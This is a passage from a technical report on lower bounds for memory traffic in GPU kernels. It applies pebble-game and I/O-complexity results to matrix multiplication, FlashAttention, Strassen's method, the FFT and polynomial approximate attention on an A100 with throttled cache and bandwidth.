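| Writing the result, mn | 101 MB | 101 MB |
| Minimum DRAM traffic | 281 MB | 610 MB |
| Transfer time at 1,555 GB/s | 0.18 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Arithmetic at peak speed | 1.32 ms | 1.32 ms |

The 281 MB bound is a little too high because the theorem assumes that none of the matrices fits in fast memory, while the tokens' data takes up 34 MB and fits in the full L2. A program could keep that data there, read each weight once and write each result once. This would move 235 MB in total, which is the compulsory traffic. With 5 MB of fast memory, the assumption holds, and a real tiling comes close to the bound. Splitting the output into a 3 by 7 grid of tiles, each about 1,366 by 1,756 numbers, moves 638 MB.

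The transfers take about 0.4 ms and the arithmetic takes 1.3 ms, so a program that overlapped them well would lose nothing to this throttle. A loss of 80% means the run takes at least 6.6 ms, which is far longer than the bound can account for.

Treating the L2 as the only fast memory overstates the minimum data movement. Savage's *Memory Hierarchies I* extends the game to more than two levels, where the S that limits traffic across a boundary includes all storage on the processor's side. On the A100, this includes 44 MB of registers and shared memory, which the throttle does not affect. The throttle therefore reduces total storage only from 84 to 49 MB, although pooling memory spread across 108 SMs would be difficult in a practical program.

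The order in which the SMs process tiles could explain part of the gap. Tuned kernels keep their running sums in registers and use the L2 to share inputs among the SMs. If all 108 SMs move through their tiles in step, each piece of input comes from DRAM once per round of 108 tiles and then goes to every SM that needs it. The table's figures are for the case where nothing stays in the 5 MB L2 from one round to the next.

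| Order of the 128 by 128 tiles | Input per round | DRAM traffic | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 9 by 12 | 22 MB | 0.7 GB | 0.47 ms |
| Down the columns (32 tiles each) | 38 MB | 1.2 GB | 0.76 ms |
| Along the rows (96 tiles each) | 103 MB | 3.0 GB | 1.9 ms |
| No sharing between SMs | 226 MB | 6.5 GB | 4.2 ms |

The simulated kernel can't have gone along the rows without reusing data between rounds. It used at most 19% of DRAM bandwidth on the full chip, so if it ran near peak speed, it moved at most about 390 MB, which is not far above the minimum. Perhaps it went down the columns, so that the 34 MB of token data stayed in the full L2 from round to round. A smaller L2 would lose this reuse all at once, which fits the threshold that Ma and Forzani observed. But even without this reuse, the column order would need only 0.76 ms of transfers, so the sharing within each round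 must have broken down as well.

SMs that drift out of step would have this effect. Each tile takes 128 steps. In block order, the SMs together bring in 172 KB of new input per step, so a 5 MB L2 holds roughly the last 30 steps. An SM that falls further behind has to fetch its data from DRAM again. In row order, the same L2 holds only about six steps, and a step lasts 512 clock cycles at peak speed, less than a single DRAM access. The full L2 allows eight times as much drift.

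Stream-K itself may have introduced some drift between SMs. If each SM gets an equal share of the steps, it processes the equivalent of 28.4 tiles, so most SMs start partway through a tile, at different positions. Osama and colleagues also describe hybrid schedules that keep most of the work aligned, and Ma and Forzani do not say which kind of schedule they ran.

Cutting associativity from 16 slots per set to two does some harm by itself. If addresses scatter at random and the useful data equals half the cache's capacity, about a tenth of that data doesn't fit with two slots per set, because too much of it competes for the same slots. With 16 slots per set, under 0.1% doesn't fit.

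Automatic cache eviction is probably less important. The textbook chapter *Memory-Hierarchy Tradeoffs* analyses caches that use it separately from the pebble game, by comparing them with optimal eviction. A standard result is that evicting the least recently used data causes at most about twice as many transfers as optimal eviction would in a cache half the size. For the best tile order here, that is at most 1.6 GB, or 1.1 ms, which still fits within the arithmetic time.

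Reordering the computation could address most of these causes. A programmer could change the tile order, make the SMs wait for one another every few steps, or copy the inputs into a layout that avoids conflicts. In theory, the recovered share for this throttle could be close to 1, though the extra waiting and copying would reduce it.

Other simulations show that a compute-bound kernel can absorb extra cache misses, but not always. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* compares an H100, whose L2 is split into two parts that both store copies of shared data, with a hypothetical H100 with a single L2. In an attention kernel during prefill, the split raised L2 misses by 20% but changed the running time by only 0.02%. Many of those misses were served by the other part of the L2, which slows a kernel less than going to DRAM. But a convolution from the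 image model ResNet-50, which would normally be compute-bound, ran 20.7% faster with the single L2.

The same calculation applies to DRAM bandwidth. At an eighth of the A100's bandwidth, moving the compulsory 235 MB takes 1.2 ms, slightly less than the arithmetic, so in theory a kernel could recover all of the 34% loss. The two throttles together are much harder to offset, because moving 610 MB at that speed takes 3.1 ms, more than twice as long as the arithmetic. Ma and Forzani found that combining throttles like these caused a larger loss than their separate effects would suggest. The bound gives a reason to expect this even from a perfectly ordered kernel.

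### Worked example: an eighth of the L2 bandwidth

An L2 bandwidth throttle limits traffic between the L2 and the SMs. The fast memory in this case is the SM's own storage, which is far smaller than the L2. At each position along the k dimension, a square tile of side t needs 2t numbers, or 4t bytes, for 2t² operations, so its intensity is t/2 operations per byte.

The usual tile of side 128 gives 64 operations per byte. Osama and colleagues reached 99% of peak with it, although the L2 bandwidth of 2.8 TB/s measured by microbenchmark would be too low for this tile even on the full chip. The L2 evidently delivers more to a tiled kernel than it did to that benchmark. A tile of side 256 gives 128 operations per byte and halves the traffic, but its 256 × 256 running sums are 32-bit numbers. They take up 256 KB, which is the SM's entire register file, leaving no room for the inputs.

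A register-based kernel therefore cannot quite double the reuse, and even doubling it would leave a fourfold shortage after an eightfold cut. Keeping some running sums in shared memory would raise the limit. An SM has 420 KB of registers and shared memory combined, enough for a tile of side 328. By the lower bound, no ordering of the standard algorithm can exceed 164 operations per byte with that much storage, which is 2.6 times the usual tile's reuse. At least a threefold shortage would remain, and accesses to the running sums would compete with other accesses for the shared memory's ports.

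How much speed greater reuse recovers depends on how much L2 bandwidth the kernel had to spare before the throttle. A kernel with none to spare falls to 12.5% of its original speed, and doubling reuse raises that to 25%, which recovers 0.14 of the lost speed. The simulated kernel had more to spare and fell only to 34%. Doubling its reuse would raise that to 68% at best, recovering about 0.5 of the loss, but the 128 by 256 tile that CUTLASS offers provides only about a third of that gain.

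Newer chips such as the H100 can also reduce this traffic by grouping neighbouring SMs into a cluster, where one request to the L2 can deliver the same tile to several SMs. Eight SMs in a 4 by 2 cluster, each with a tile of side 128, need 768 rows and columns of input between them. Separately they would need 2,048, so the cluster cuts L2 traffic by a factor of 2.7. The H100 also has a unit that merges up to four requests for the same data from SMs in the same part of the chip.

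In the H100 simulations of a multiplication of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, kernels without clusters ran up to 2.64 times as fast when the L2 had more bandwidth. Kernels with 4 by 2 clusters gained little, because they were already compute-bound. However, clusters of eight don't fit neatly into the chip's working SMs, so some SMs stay idle. As a result, even with 16 times the L2 bandwidth, the kernels with clusters reached only 90% of the speed of those without. This is a reason to avoid large clusters on an unthrottled chip, but they could be well worth using under a bandwidth throttle. If a kernel already uses them, rewriting it can recover much less of the speed lost to the throttle.

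A throttle on shared-memory ports is even harder to offset. Here the fast memory is the registers, which belong to individual threads. Threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and a kernel typically splits a 128 by 128 tile among four warps, each computing a 64 by 64 part. By the same formula, a warp does 32 operations for each byte it reads from shared memory. The full A100 needs 16 operations per byte to reach peak speed. With an eighth of the ports, it needs about 128, so the kernel runs at a quarter of peak speed.

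Each thread can use at most 255 registers, so a warp can hold about 8,160 running sums, or a square of about 90 by 90. That would allow 45 operations per byte, 1.4 times as many as before, and would raise the kernel from 25% to 35% of peak. The recovered share is about 0.14, and a real kernel would get less because it needs some registers for inputs and addresses. The H100 loosens this limit by letting four warps work together on one larger multiplication. On the A100, a kernel that uses only the standard algorithm in 16-bit precision can do almost nothing to offset a port throttle.

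## Tiling and fusion in attention

Attention contains two matrix multiplications, and the first produces a very large matrix that is used only once. A kernel that uses each piece of this matrix as soon as it is computed, then discards it, avoids most of the memory traffic. This also changes how traffic depends on S, so a memory throttle affects attention differently from an ordinary matrix multiplication.

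### Attention and the plain method

A transformer layer runs attention in several independent heads. Within a head, each of the N tokens has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of d numbers. The head dimension d is usually 64 or 128. Stacking the lists gives three N by d matrices, Q, K and V, and attention then takes three steps:

1. Multiply Q by the transpose of K. This gives an N by N matrix of scores, one for each pair of a query and a key.
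2. Apply softmax to each row, which replaces each score x with e^x divided by the sum of e^x over the row. The results are positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Multiply the weights by V, so that each token's output is a weighted average of the values.

The plain method runs each step as a separate kernel. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, used it as their baseline. The first kernel writes N² scores to slow memory, the second reads them and writes N² weights, and the third reads the weights. Adding the inputs and the output gives

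traffic = 4N² + 4Nd

Only the 4Nd term, which counts the numbers in the inputs and output, is compulsory traffic. For 4,096 tokens, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, the plain method moves 138 MB per head, of which 4.2 MB is compulsory. The two matrix multiplications take 4N²d operations, or 8.6 billion, so the plain method does about 62 operations per byte. This ratio approaches d/2, or 64, as the sequence gets longer, but can't exceed it. The A100's ridge point for DRAM is about 200 operations per byte, so the plain method is memory-bound even without a throttle. A method that moved only the compulsory data would do N/2, or 2,048, operations per byte.

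Softmax makes the three steps hard to fuse. Each weight depends on a sum over the whole row, so a kernel seems to need all N scores in a row before it can use any of them. It would then have to keep the row in fast memory or reread the keys. *FuseMax* (2024) classifies attention algorithms by the number of passes they must make over their input, and describes an accelerator whose on-chip memory need not grow with sequence length.

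### The running softmax

Programs subtract the largest score in the row from every score before taking exponentials, because e^x overflows when x is large. The usual way of doing this reads the row three times: to find the maximum, to compute the sum, and to compute the weights. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, combined the first two passes. Their program keeps a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ, and updates both when it reads a new score x:

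m_new = max(m, x)

ℓ_new = ℓ × e^(m − m_new) + e^(x − m_new)

If the maximum has risen, multiplying the old sum by e^(m − m_new) reduces it to what it would have been with the new maximum. The final sum is exactly what separate passes would give.

This cuts memory accesses from four per score to three. On an Nvidia V100, softmax ran about 1.3 times as fast for large batches of long rows, close to the 1.33-fold cut in traffic. With batches of only ten rows, the speedup was about 1.15, because latency rather than bandwidth limited the speed.

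The same rule can merge whole blocks of scores, in any order. For attention, the program also keeps a running output and rescales it in the same way. The example below has one query, four keys in two blocks, and values that are single numbers.

| | Scores | Values | Maximum | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 1, 3 | 10, 20 | 3 | 1.1353 | 18.81 |
| Second block | 2, 5 | 30, 40 | 5 | 1.0498 | 39.53 |
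| Merged | | | 5 | 1.2034 | 36.88 |

The first block's maximum was 3 and the new one is 5, so the first block's sum is multiplied by e^(3 − 5), or 0.1353, which reduces it to 0.1537. Adding the second block's 1.0498 gives 1.2034. The merged output is 36.88, the average of 18.81 and 39.53 weighted by 0.1537 and 1.0498. A softmax over all four scores at once gives the same result, but the merged calculation never needed more than two scores in fast memory.

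### How FlashAttention works

FlashAttention combines the running softmax with tiling. It divides K and V into blocks of S/4d rows. The blocks of Q are the same size but have at most d rows, so that the scores for one pair of blocks also fit in fast memory. The kernel then works as follows:

1. Load a block of keys and the matching block of values.
2. Load a block of queries, along with their outputs, maxima and sums so far.
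3. Compute the scores for these queries and keys, then each row's maximum, exponentials and sum.
4. Merge the results into the running outputs, maxima and sums, and write these back to slow memory.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every block of queries, then start again with the next block of keys and values.

The scores never leave fast memory. The kernel reads K and V only once, but it goes through all the queries and outputs once for each block of keys. There are 4Nd/S blocks of keys, and each pass moves about 3Nd words, so the total is about 12N²d²/S. Dao and colleagues proved that the traffic is of order N²d²/S for any S between d and Nd.

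The result is exact attention, apart from rounding. The kernel computes the same products as the plain method and adds a few multiplications for rescaling, so it is almost a pure reordering.

In 2022 the team compared it with the standard implementation on an A100, using the attention dimensions of the language model GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 tokens and a head dimension of 64. The test covered both the forward pass and the backward pass used in training.

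| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| DRAM traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Run time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved about a ninth of the data and finished 5.7 times as fast. (The reported operation counts for both methods look too low. With the stated batch of 64 sequences and 16 heads, the forward pass alone takes about 275 billion operations. The 13% increase is plausible, because the backward pass recomputes the attention scores.) Training GPT-2 small took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 9.5 days for the widely used Hugging Face implementation and 4.7 for Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

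A bandwidth throttle would probably have slowed FlashAttention less than the standard method. By these figures, FlashAttention averaged about 600 GB/s, or 39% of the A100's DRAM bandwidth, so halving the chip's bandwidth might not have slowed it much. The standard method averaged 970 GB/s and probably used the full bandwidth in some steps.

In another test, larger blocks reduced the number of passes and the run time until the blocks reached 256 rows. At that point, other limits, such as arithmetic, determined the run time. Shrinking the fast memory would push a kernel back toward smaller blocks, with more passes and a longer run time.

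For a chip throttled today, this gain is reserve, and the kernel that Ma and Forzani throttled was already a version of FlashAttention.

Cutting memory traffic at one level gives a less than proportional speedup if another level limits the kernel. *The Art of Closed-Formula Defaults* (2026) compares fused and unfused attention on an AMD GPU with 16,384 tokens and a head dimension of 128. The unfused version moves 4,329 MB to and from DRAM, while the fused version needs only 34 MB if it reads and writes everything once. Yet the fused version was only 1.5 times as fast. For short sequences it was slower, because passing the scores between the two multiplications through on-chip memory took longer than the DRAM traffic it saved.

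### The lower bound for exact attention

Dao and colleagues proved only that no exact algorithm can beat order N²d²/S at all sizes of fast memory at once. They argued that when S is about Nd, the formula gives about Nd, which is the traffic any algorithm needs to read the inputs and write the output. This left open whether a better algorithm existed for the smaller memories that chips have.

Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, settled the question for algorithms that use standard matrix multiplication. The minimum traffic is of order

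min(N²d/√S, N²d²/S)

Both terms equal N² when S = d². For larger S, the second term is smaller, and FlashAttention achieves it.

The proof for large memories uses Hong and Kung's division of the computation into phases of S transfers. Each phase has at most 2S values available as inputs and passes on at most 2S values. Each score is a sum of d products that can be split between phases by passing on a partial sum, but the 2S limits allow this for only a few times S scores per phase. A phase must compute any other score in full, which requires a whole query and a whole key. If these scores involve I queries and J keys, then (I + J) × d is at most 2S, so I × J is at most S²/d². A phase therefore computes at most on the order of S²/d² scores. Computing all N² scores takes at least about N²d²/S² phases of S transfers each, or N²d²/S transfers in total.

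In an ordinary matrix multiplication, the results take up room in fast memory until the program writes them out, so reuse grows only with √S, where S is the size of fast memory. Attention can discard each score right after using it, so almost all of the fast memory can hold queries, outputs, keys and values, and reuse grows in proportion to S.

When S is below d², any method has to move at least about N² words. Writing out the scores adds only N² more, so avoiding this no longer saves much. Saha and Ye's algorithm for this case uses square tiles, writes the exponentials of the scores to slow memory and reads them back for the second multiplication. It moves on the order of N²d/√S words, fewer than FlashAttention would.

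The classic pebble game requires all the inputs of an operation to be in fast memory at once, but real programs often build up a sum piece by piece. *The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* shows that the bound for attention is the same when the game allows this.

### Why fast matrix multiplication does not help

The phase argument does not cover methods such as Strassen's, so Saha and Ye proved a second bound that does not use a computation graph. It relies on communication complexity, the study of how long a message must be for its recipient to work out an answer.

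The argument first splits a run into epochs of S transfers. Doubling the fast memory from S to 2S numbers lets the program do all of an epoch's reads at the start and all of its writes at the end. In between, it has only the 2S numbers in fast memory. Suppose it computes B scores in that time.

Suppose that Alice knows Q and K, and Bob knows neither. Alice sends Bob the 2S numbers in fast memory at the start of the epoch. Bob runs the same program from that state and gets the same B scores. The contents of fast memory are therefore a compressed description of those scores, however the program multiplies.

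For some matrices, no such description can be very short. Saha and Ye choose keys such that any d of them are linearly independent. Whoever chooses a query can then give any d of its scores whatever values they like. If the B scores are spread over many queries, they can take so many combinations of values that the message must contain at least d√(B/2) numbers, or B/4 if that is smaller. Since the message contains only 2S numbers, B can be at most about 8S²/d², or 8S if that is larger. The number of epochs follows as before, and the minimum traffic is of order

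min(N²d²/S, N²)

For S above d², this is the same as the bound for standard multiplication, so fast multiplication may save arithmetic but can't reduce attention's memory traffic by more than a constant factor.

The proof assumes that the numbers come from a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values, and that this set has more than N members. Without a limit on the values, a program could pack both matrices into a single real number with endless digits, and counting the numbers moved would be meaningless as a measure of traffic. If every entry is 0 or 1, the proven bound is weaker by a factor of log²N. The theorem describes an idealised machine, since chips use floating-point numbers, which are rounded, but nothing suggests that rounding would let a program beat the bound.

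The second assumption is that the program computes every entry of the score matrix, even if it never writes them out. Approximate attention avoids computing every entry, and *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* (2026) studies how far its memory traffic can be reduced. *FlashBoB* (2026), which applies the same bound to higher derivatives of attention, notes that the bound does not cover an algorithm that is given a precomputed attention matrix.

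The bound is also worst-case. The proof uses keys that are as hard to compress as possible, but a trained model's keys may have patterns that a program could exploit. The theorem does not rule out an exact method that moves less data on such keys, though the method would have to find the patterns with little overhead.

Saha and Ye showed that when S is below d², attention takes about as much memory traffic as multiplying an N × d matrix by a d × N matrix. The exact minimum traffic for that multiplication is still unknown when fast matrix multiplication is allowed.

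### The backward pass

Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the error would change if each input changed slightly. The plain method writes several more N by N matrices to slow memory and reads them back. FlashAttention keeps only the outputs and each row's softmax statistics, and recomputes the scores block by block. Dao and colleagues proved that the memory traffic of its backward pass is also of order N²d²/S.

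Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes*, proved a matching lower bound for standard matrix multiplication:

min((N²d² + Nd³)/S, (N²d + Nd²)/√S)

The extra terms come from the multiplications by the weight matrices that produce the queries and keys. When the sequence is longer than d, as it nearly always is, these terms don't affect the order of the result. The crossover is again at S = d². Below it, an algorithm that works in square blocks and writes the attention matrix to slow memory moves less data than FlashAttention. A capacity throttle should therefore increase the traffic of training and prefill attention at the same rate.

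Li and colleagues did not extend their proof to fast matrix multiplication, arguing that these methods have large overheads and run poorly in parallel on GPUs. Their bound would still hold if another nonlinear function replaced softmax, because the program would still have to compute the scores. The bound is too high for linear attention, which can multiply K and V first and never compute the scores.

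### Worked example: cutting fast memory with d = 128

The calculations from here on are new. They apply the formulas above to the A100.

With a head dimension of 128, the crossover is at 16,384 words, or 32 KB in 16-bit numbers. Li and colleagues, who assume 32-bit numbers, put it at 65.5 KB and conclude that an old Nvidia GTX 1060, with 48 KB per SM, is below it. With 16-bit numbers, the same chip would be above it, because twice as many words fit in the same memory.

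In the table, the fused kernel keeps a block of queries and their outputs in fast memory and streams the keys and values past them, as later versions of FlashAttention do. This moves about 4N²d²/S + 2Nd words, where the first term is a third of the main term for the original FlashAttention. The unfused kernel uses good tiles for both multiplications but writes the N² exponentials to slow memory and reads them back. The table gives the traffic for one head with 4,096 tokens and leaves out small working buffers.

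| Fast memory | S compared with d² | Fused | Unfused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 KB | 8 | 19 MB | 96 MB |
| 128 KB | 4 | 36 MB | 110 MB |
| 64 KB | 2 | 69 MB | 132 MB |
| 32 KB | 1 | 136 MB | 169 MB |
| 16 KB | 1/2 | 271 MB | 224 MB |
| 8 KB | 1/4 | 539 MB | 303 MB |

Each halving of fast memory almost doubles the fused kernel's traffic. The unfused kernel's traffic grows slowly at first, because most of it comes from the N² terms, which don't depend on S. The two kernels move equal amounts of data when fast memory is about 22 KB, slightly below d² because of the constant factors. Below that size, the fused kernel moves more data than the unfused one.

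An A100 SM has up to 164 KB of shared memory, about five times the crossover. An eightfold cut would leave about 20 KB, just below the point where fusion stops helping, so switching to the unfused kernel would save only a few percent. If shared memory is cut from 128 KB to 16 KB, the fused kernel's traffic grows 7.6 times, and switching methods limits the increase to 6.3 times. Each SM also has 256 KB of registers, which reduce the effect if the program can use them for queries and outputs. Ma and Forzani's designs do not reduce shared-memory capacity, but a chip could be built with less of it.

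### What exact attention cannot avoid

An exact kernel must transfer its inputs and outputs at least once, and it must reread data when its blocks are small. How much each of these slows the kernel depends on which level of memory the throttle limits.

Rereading matters most between the SMs and the L2 cache. If bandwidth there falls by a factor of α, attention needs α times as much fast memory to restore the balance between arithmetic and transfers, whereas matrix multiplication needs α² times as much. But cutting an SM's capacity eightfold multiplies attention's traffic by about eight, compared with 2.8 for matrix multiplication.

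Rewriting can offset more of an L2 bandwidth throttle in attention than in matrix multiplication. A block of b queries does b operations for each byte of keys and values it reads. The full A100 needs about 110 operations per byte from the L2 to reach peak, so a block of 128 queries is enough. At an eighth of the L2 bandwidth it needs about 890, and the same kernel falls to 14% of peak. Doubling the block raises this to 29%, for a recovered share of 0.17. If queries and 32-bit outputs could fill all 420 KB of an SM's registers and shared memory, the block would hold 560 queries and the kernel would reach 63% of peak, for a recovered share of 0.57. A real kernel would recover much less, because it also needs room for keys, values and scores.

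Sharing data between SMs could raise this limit on chips that support it. *FlatAttention* (2026) describes how neighbouring processors can share data to work on one larger block. It calculates that this cuts traffic from slow memory by a factor of 6.6 for 4,096 tokens and blocks of 128.

An L2 capacity throttle should do much less damage. The keys and values of one head take up 2 MB for 4,096 tokens, so even a 5 MB L2 can hold them for sequences of up to about 10,000 tokens. For longer sequences, the 108 SMs can work on the same head at once. If each SM takes 128 queries, together they process 13,824. As long as the SMs stay roughly in step, the chip reads each key and value from DRAM once for all of those queries.

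Compulsory DRAM traffic limits the intensity that attention can reach. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which halves the arithmetic and lowers the best possible intensity from N/2 to about N/4. At an eighth of the A100's DRAM bandwidth, the ridge is at about 1,600 operations per byte, so prefill attention can still reach peak speed for sequences longer than about 6,400 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, it can't exceed 16% of peak. An exact rewrite could help only by also fusing the steps before or after attention, so that the queries, keys, values or outputs don't all have to pass through DRAM.

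During decode, the N² attention scores in the bound drop to N per head, and no later queries in the same step can reuse the KV cache data. Exact attention therefore slows in proportion to the loss of DRAM bandwidth, whatever the tile size.

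## Where a different algorithm lowers the bound

Each pebble-game bound applies to the operations of one algorithm, so a different algorithm that computes the same result may move less data than the best ordering of the original operations.

### Strassen's method

The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, by splitting each into four blocks and computing eight products of half-size blocks. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough. Each of his products multiplies a block, or a sum or difference of blocks, from A by one from B, as in (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂). Adding and subtracting the seven products gives the four blocks of the result. The same method works within each product, so doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by seven instead of eight, and the total grows as n^(log₂7), or about n^2.81.

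The traffic falls for the same reason. Once the blocks have a side of about √S, a program can multiply two of them with about S transfers. The schoolbook method needs (n/√S)³ such products, which gives the familiar n³/√S. Strassen's needs fewer, and its traffic is of order

(n/√S)^(log₂7) × S

Bilardi and De Stefani (2016), in *The I/O complexity of Strassen's matrix multiplication with recomputation*, proved that no ordering of Strassen's operations can beat this by more than a constant factor, even if the program recomputes intermediate results. The graph of Strassen's method contains many separate copies of the graph for a smaller multiplication. Bilardi and De Stefani chose the copies that multiply matrices of side 2√S, whose 4S outputs can't all fit in fast memory, and showed that each copy accounts for at least about S transfers. This part of the proof would work for any multiplication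 method, because it uses only the fact that the copies multiply matrices, but the number of copies depends on Strassen's method.

By the formula, Strassen's method would cut traffic between the A100's L2 and its SMs by almost half for matrices of side 4,096. The usual tile on the A100 has a side of 128, so each matrix is 32, or 2⁵, tiles across. The schoolbook method then needs 8⁵ = 32,768 tile products, and Strassen's needs 7⁵ = 16,807.

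But this count leaves out the additions, which reuse almost no data and so move a lot of it for little arithmetic. Suppose a program applies Strassen's method once. It reads A and B, writes five sums of blocks for each, writes the seven products, reads them back and writes the result. Compared with the schoolbook method, this adds 8n² words of traffic and removes an eighth of the main term, which is 2n³/√S. The added and removed traffic are equal when n is 32√S, and for smaller matrices Strassen's method moves more data.

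The table applies this count, which is new, to square matrices of 16-bit numbers.

| Traffic between | Fast memory | Matrix side | Schoolbook | Strassen, applied once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 and SMs | tile of side 128 | 4,096 | 2.2 GB | 2.2 GB |
| L2 and SMs | tile of side 128 | 16,384 | 138 GB | 125 GB |
| DRAM and L2 | 5 MB L2 | 16,384 | 11.4 GB | 14.3 GB |
| DRAM and L2 | 40 MB L2 | 16,384 | 4.4 GB | 8.2 GB |

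With a 5 MB L2 cache, the matrices would need a side of about 52,000 before Strassen's method matched the schoolbook method's DRAM traffic. With the full 40 MB, they would need a side of about 147,000. Forming the sums while reading the blocks, instead of writing them out first, doesn't help, because the seven products then read 12 blocks from each input matrix, while the schoolbook method reads eight.

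A different algorithm can slightly reduce traffic between the L2 and the SMs. In Ma and Forzani's prefill case, one application of Strassen's trick would cut this traffic by about 2%. The weights don't change from one prompt to the next, so a program could also compute their sums in advance. That would raise the saving to about 6% but would require storing 75% more weights. If an L2 bandwidth throttle had cut the kernel to 34% of its speed, the 6% saving would give a recovered share of about 0.03. Part of that would be reserve, because the method also does an eighth fewer multiplications and might have sped up the unthrottled kernel.

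Programmers seldom use it for other reasons too. The intermediate sums take up memory, and rounding them to 16 bits makes the result less accurate. The additions can't run on the A100's matrix units, which do most of its arithmetic. *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* calls Strassen-like methods "rather impractical" and harder to analyse, particularly for rectangular matrices. Theorists have lowered the exponent much further, to below 2.3714, but the constant factors in those methods are too large for them to be useful on real matrices.

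### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform turns m numbers, such as samples of a sound, into m others that describe the strength of each frequency. The classical fast Fourier transform (FFT) has log₂ m layers of m operations, and each operation combines two results from the layer before. Hong and Kung showed that a phase with about S values available can do at most on the order of S log S of these operations. The whole transform has m log₂ m, so its traffic is at least of order

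m log m / log S

A program can come close to this by carrying each group of values through as many layers as possible before writing it out. A program that completes one layer at a time, as textbooks usually present the algorithm, reloads all the data at every layer if the data does not fit in fast memory. LibreTexts' *FFTs and the Memory Hierarchy* counts log₂ n passes over the data in that case, which is 30 passes for a billion numbers. The first kind of program needs only two if its fast memory holds more than about 32,000 numbers. Steven Johnson and Matteo Frigo, who wrote the widely used FFTW library, say in slides from MIT OpenCourseWare that when and where a program does its work matters more than how much work it does.

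In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the transform in slightly fewer than m log m operations, according to Scott Aaronson (October 2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. In November it proved that about m√(log m) operations are enough in the standard model of linear circuits and that no such circuit can use fewer, according to Andreas Maier (December 2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. Hong and Kung's bound doesn't cover these algorithms because the algorithms have different graphs. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how much data the new algorithms move.

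New Fourier transform algorithms can't save much on a chip like the A100. An L2 cache throttled to 5 MB holds about 655,000 complex numbers of 8 bytes each. That is enough for a classical FFT to transform some 400 billion numbers in two passes, and the chip's DRAM can hold only about one-eightieth of that many. Any algorithm needs at least one pass, so a new one could at best halve the DRAM traffic. That gain would also be available without the throttle, since a classical FFT of a billion numbers does only about five operations per byte and is memory-bound even on the full chip.

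### Approximating attention with polynomials

Attention offers a larger saving to a program that may return a slightly different answer. Alman and Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, ask for an output in which every entry is within a small error of the exact one. Their method never computes the N by N matrix of scores:

1. Choose a polynomial P, of degree g, that stays close to e^x over the whole range of the scores.
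2. Expand P(q·k) for a query q and a key k. Every term in the expansion is a product of entries of q times a product of the matching entries of k.
3. List the query parts of these terms as a row of r numbers, and the key parts as another row of r numbers. The dot product of the two rows is P(q·k). Doing this for all N tokens gives two N by r matrices, U₁ and U₂, and U₁ times the transpose of U₂ approximates the matrix of exponentials.
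4. Multiply the transpose of U₂ by V, which gives a small r by d matrix, and then multiply U₁ by that.
5. Repeat step 4 with a column of ones in place of V. This gives the row sums that softmax divides by.

With two entries per query and the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2, there are six terms. Their query parts are 1, q₁, q₂, q₁², q₁q₂ and q₂², up to constant factors. In general, the number of terms r is the binomial coefficient "d + g choose g", where d is the number of entries per query and g is the degree of the polynomial.

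The saving comes from step 4. Softmax normally requires a program to finish computing the scores before it uses V, but the polynomial removes the exponential, so the program can multiply the keys and values first. The arithmetic then grows in proportion to N × r instead of N².

Alman and Song proved that the method runs in almost linear time, N^(1+o(1)), under two conditions. The head dimension d must grow no faster than log N, and the entries of Q, K and V must stay well below √(log N) in size. The second condition limits what a model can do more than the first. With their scaling, it keeps every score well below log N, so no weight can be more than a small power of N times another. As a result, a token in a long text can't concentrate its attention on a few others. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, describe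 this as restricting softmax to high temperatures, at which the weights are nearly uniform.

Pál András Papp, Aleksandros Sobczyk and Anastasios Zouzias worked out the traffic of this method in *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention*. A program doesn't have to store U₁ or U₂, because it can generate each row of r numbers from the d entries of one query or key. If fast memory can hold the r by d matrix from step 4, the traffic is of order Nd, which is compulsory. FlashAttention moves about Nd/S times as much data, and this ratio grows with the length of the text.

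If the r by d matrix doesn't fit, a simple tiling moves on the order of

min(Nrd²/S, Nrd/√S)

For low degrees, tiles that load only some of the entries in each row reduce the traffic further. A program can form C(w + g, g) terms from w entries, so a few loads produce a wide piece of U₁. In every case, the traffic remains almost linear in N as long as r grows more slowly than any power of N.

r is the obstacle at the head dimensions of current models. The table gives the number of terms and the size of the r by d matrix in 16-bit numbers.

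| Degree of polynomial | Terms, d = 16 | Matrix size, d = 16 | Terms, d = 128 | Matrix size, d = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.5 KB | 129 | 33 KB |
| 2 | 153 | 4.9 KB | 8,385 | 2.1 MB |
| 3 | 969 | 31 KB | 366,145 | 94 MB |
| 4 | 4,845 | 155 KB | 12,082,785 | 3.1 GB |

A polynomial of degree 3 can match e^x to within about 1% when x lies between −1 and 1, but scores in trained models often cover a much wider range. With a head dimension of d = 128, even this degree would reduce the arithmetic only for texts of more than 366,000 tokens. Papp and his co-authors acknowledge that r can be prohibitively large in practice. A model with a head dimension of 16 could use the method on texts of a few thousand tokens, but its developers would have to train it that way.

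Even where the method works, it would be a poor way to offset a throttle. With the simple tiling, arithmetic and memory traffic both shrink by a factor of about N/r, so arithmetic intensity stays roughly the same. A chip without a throttle would gain the same speedup, so the throttled chip would remain just as far behind in relative terms.

### A hardness result that lost its assumption

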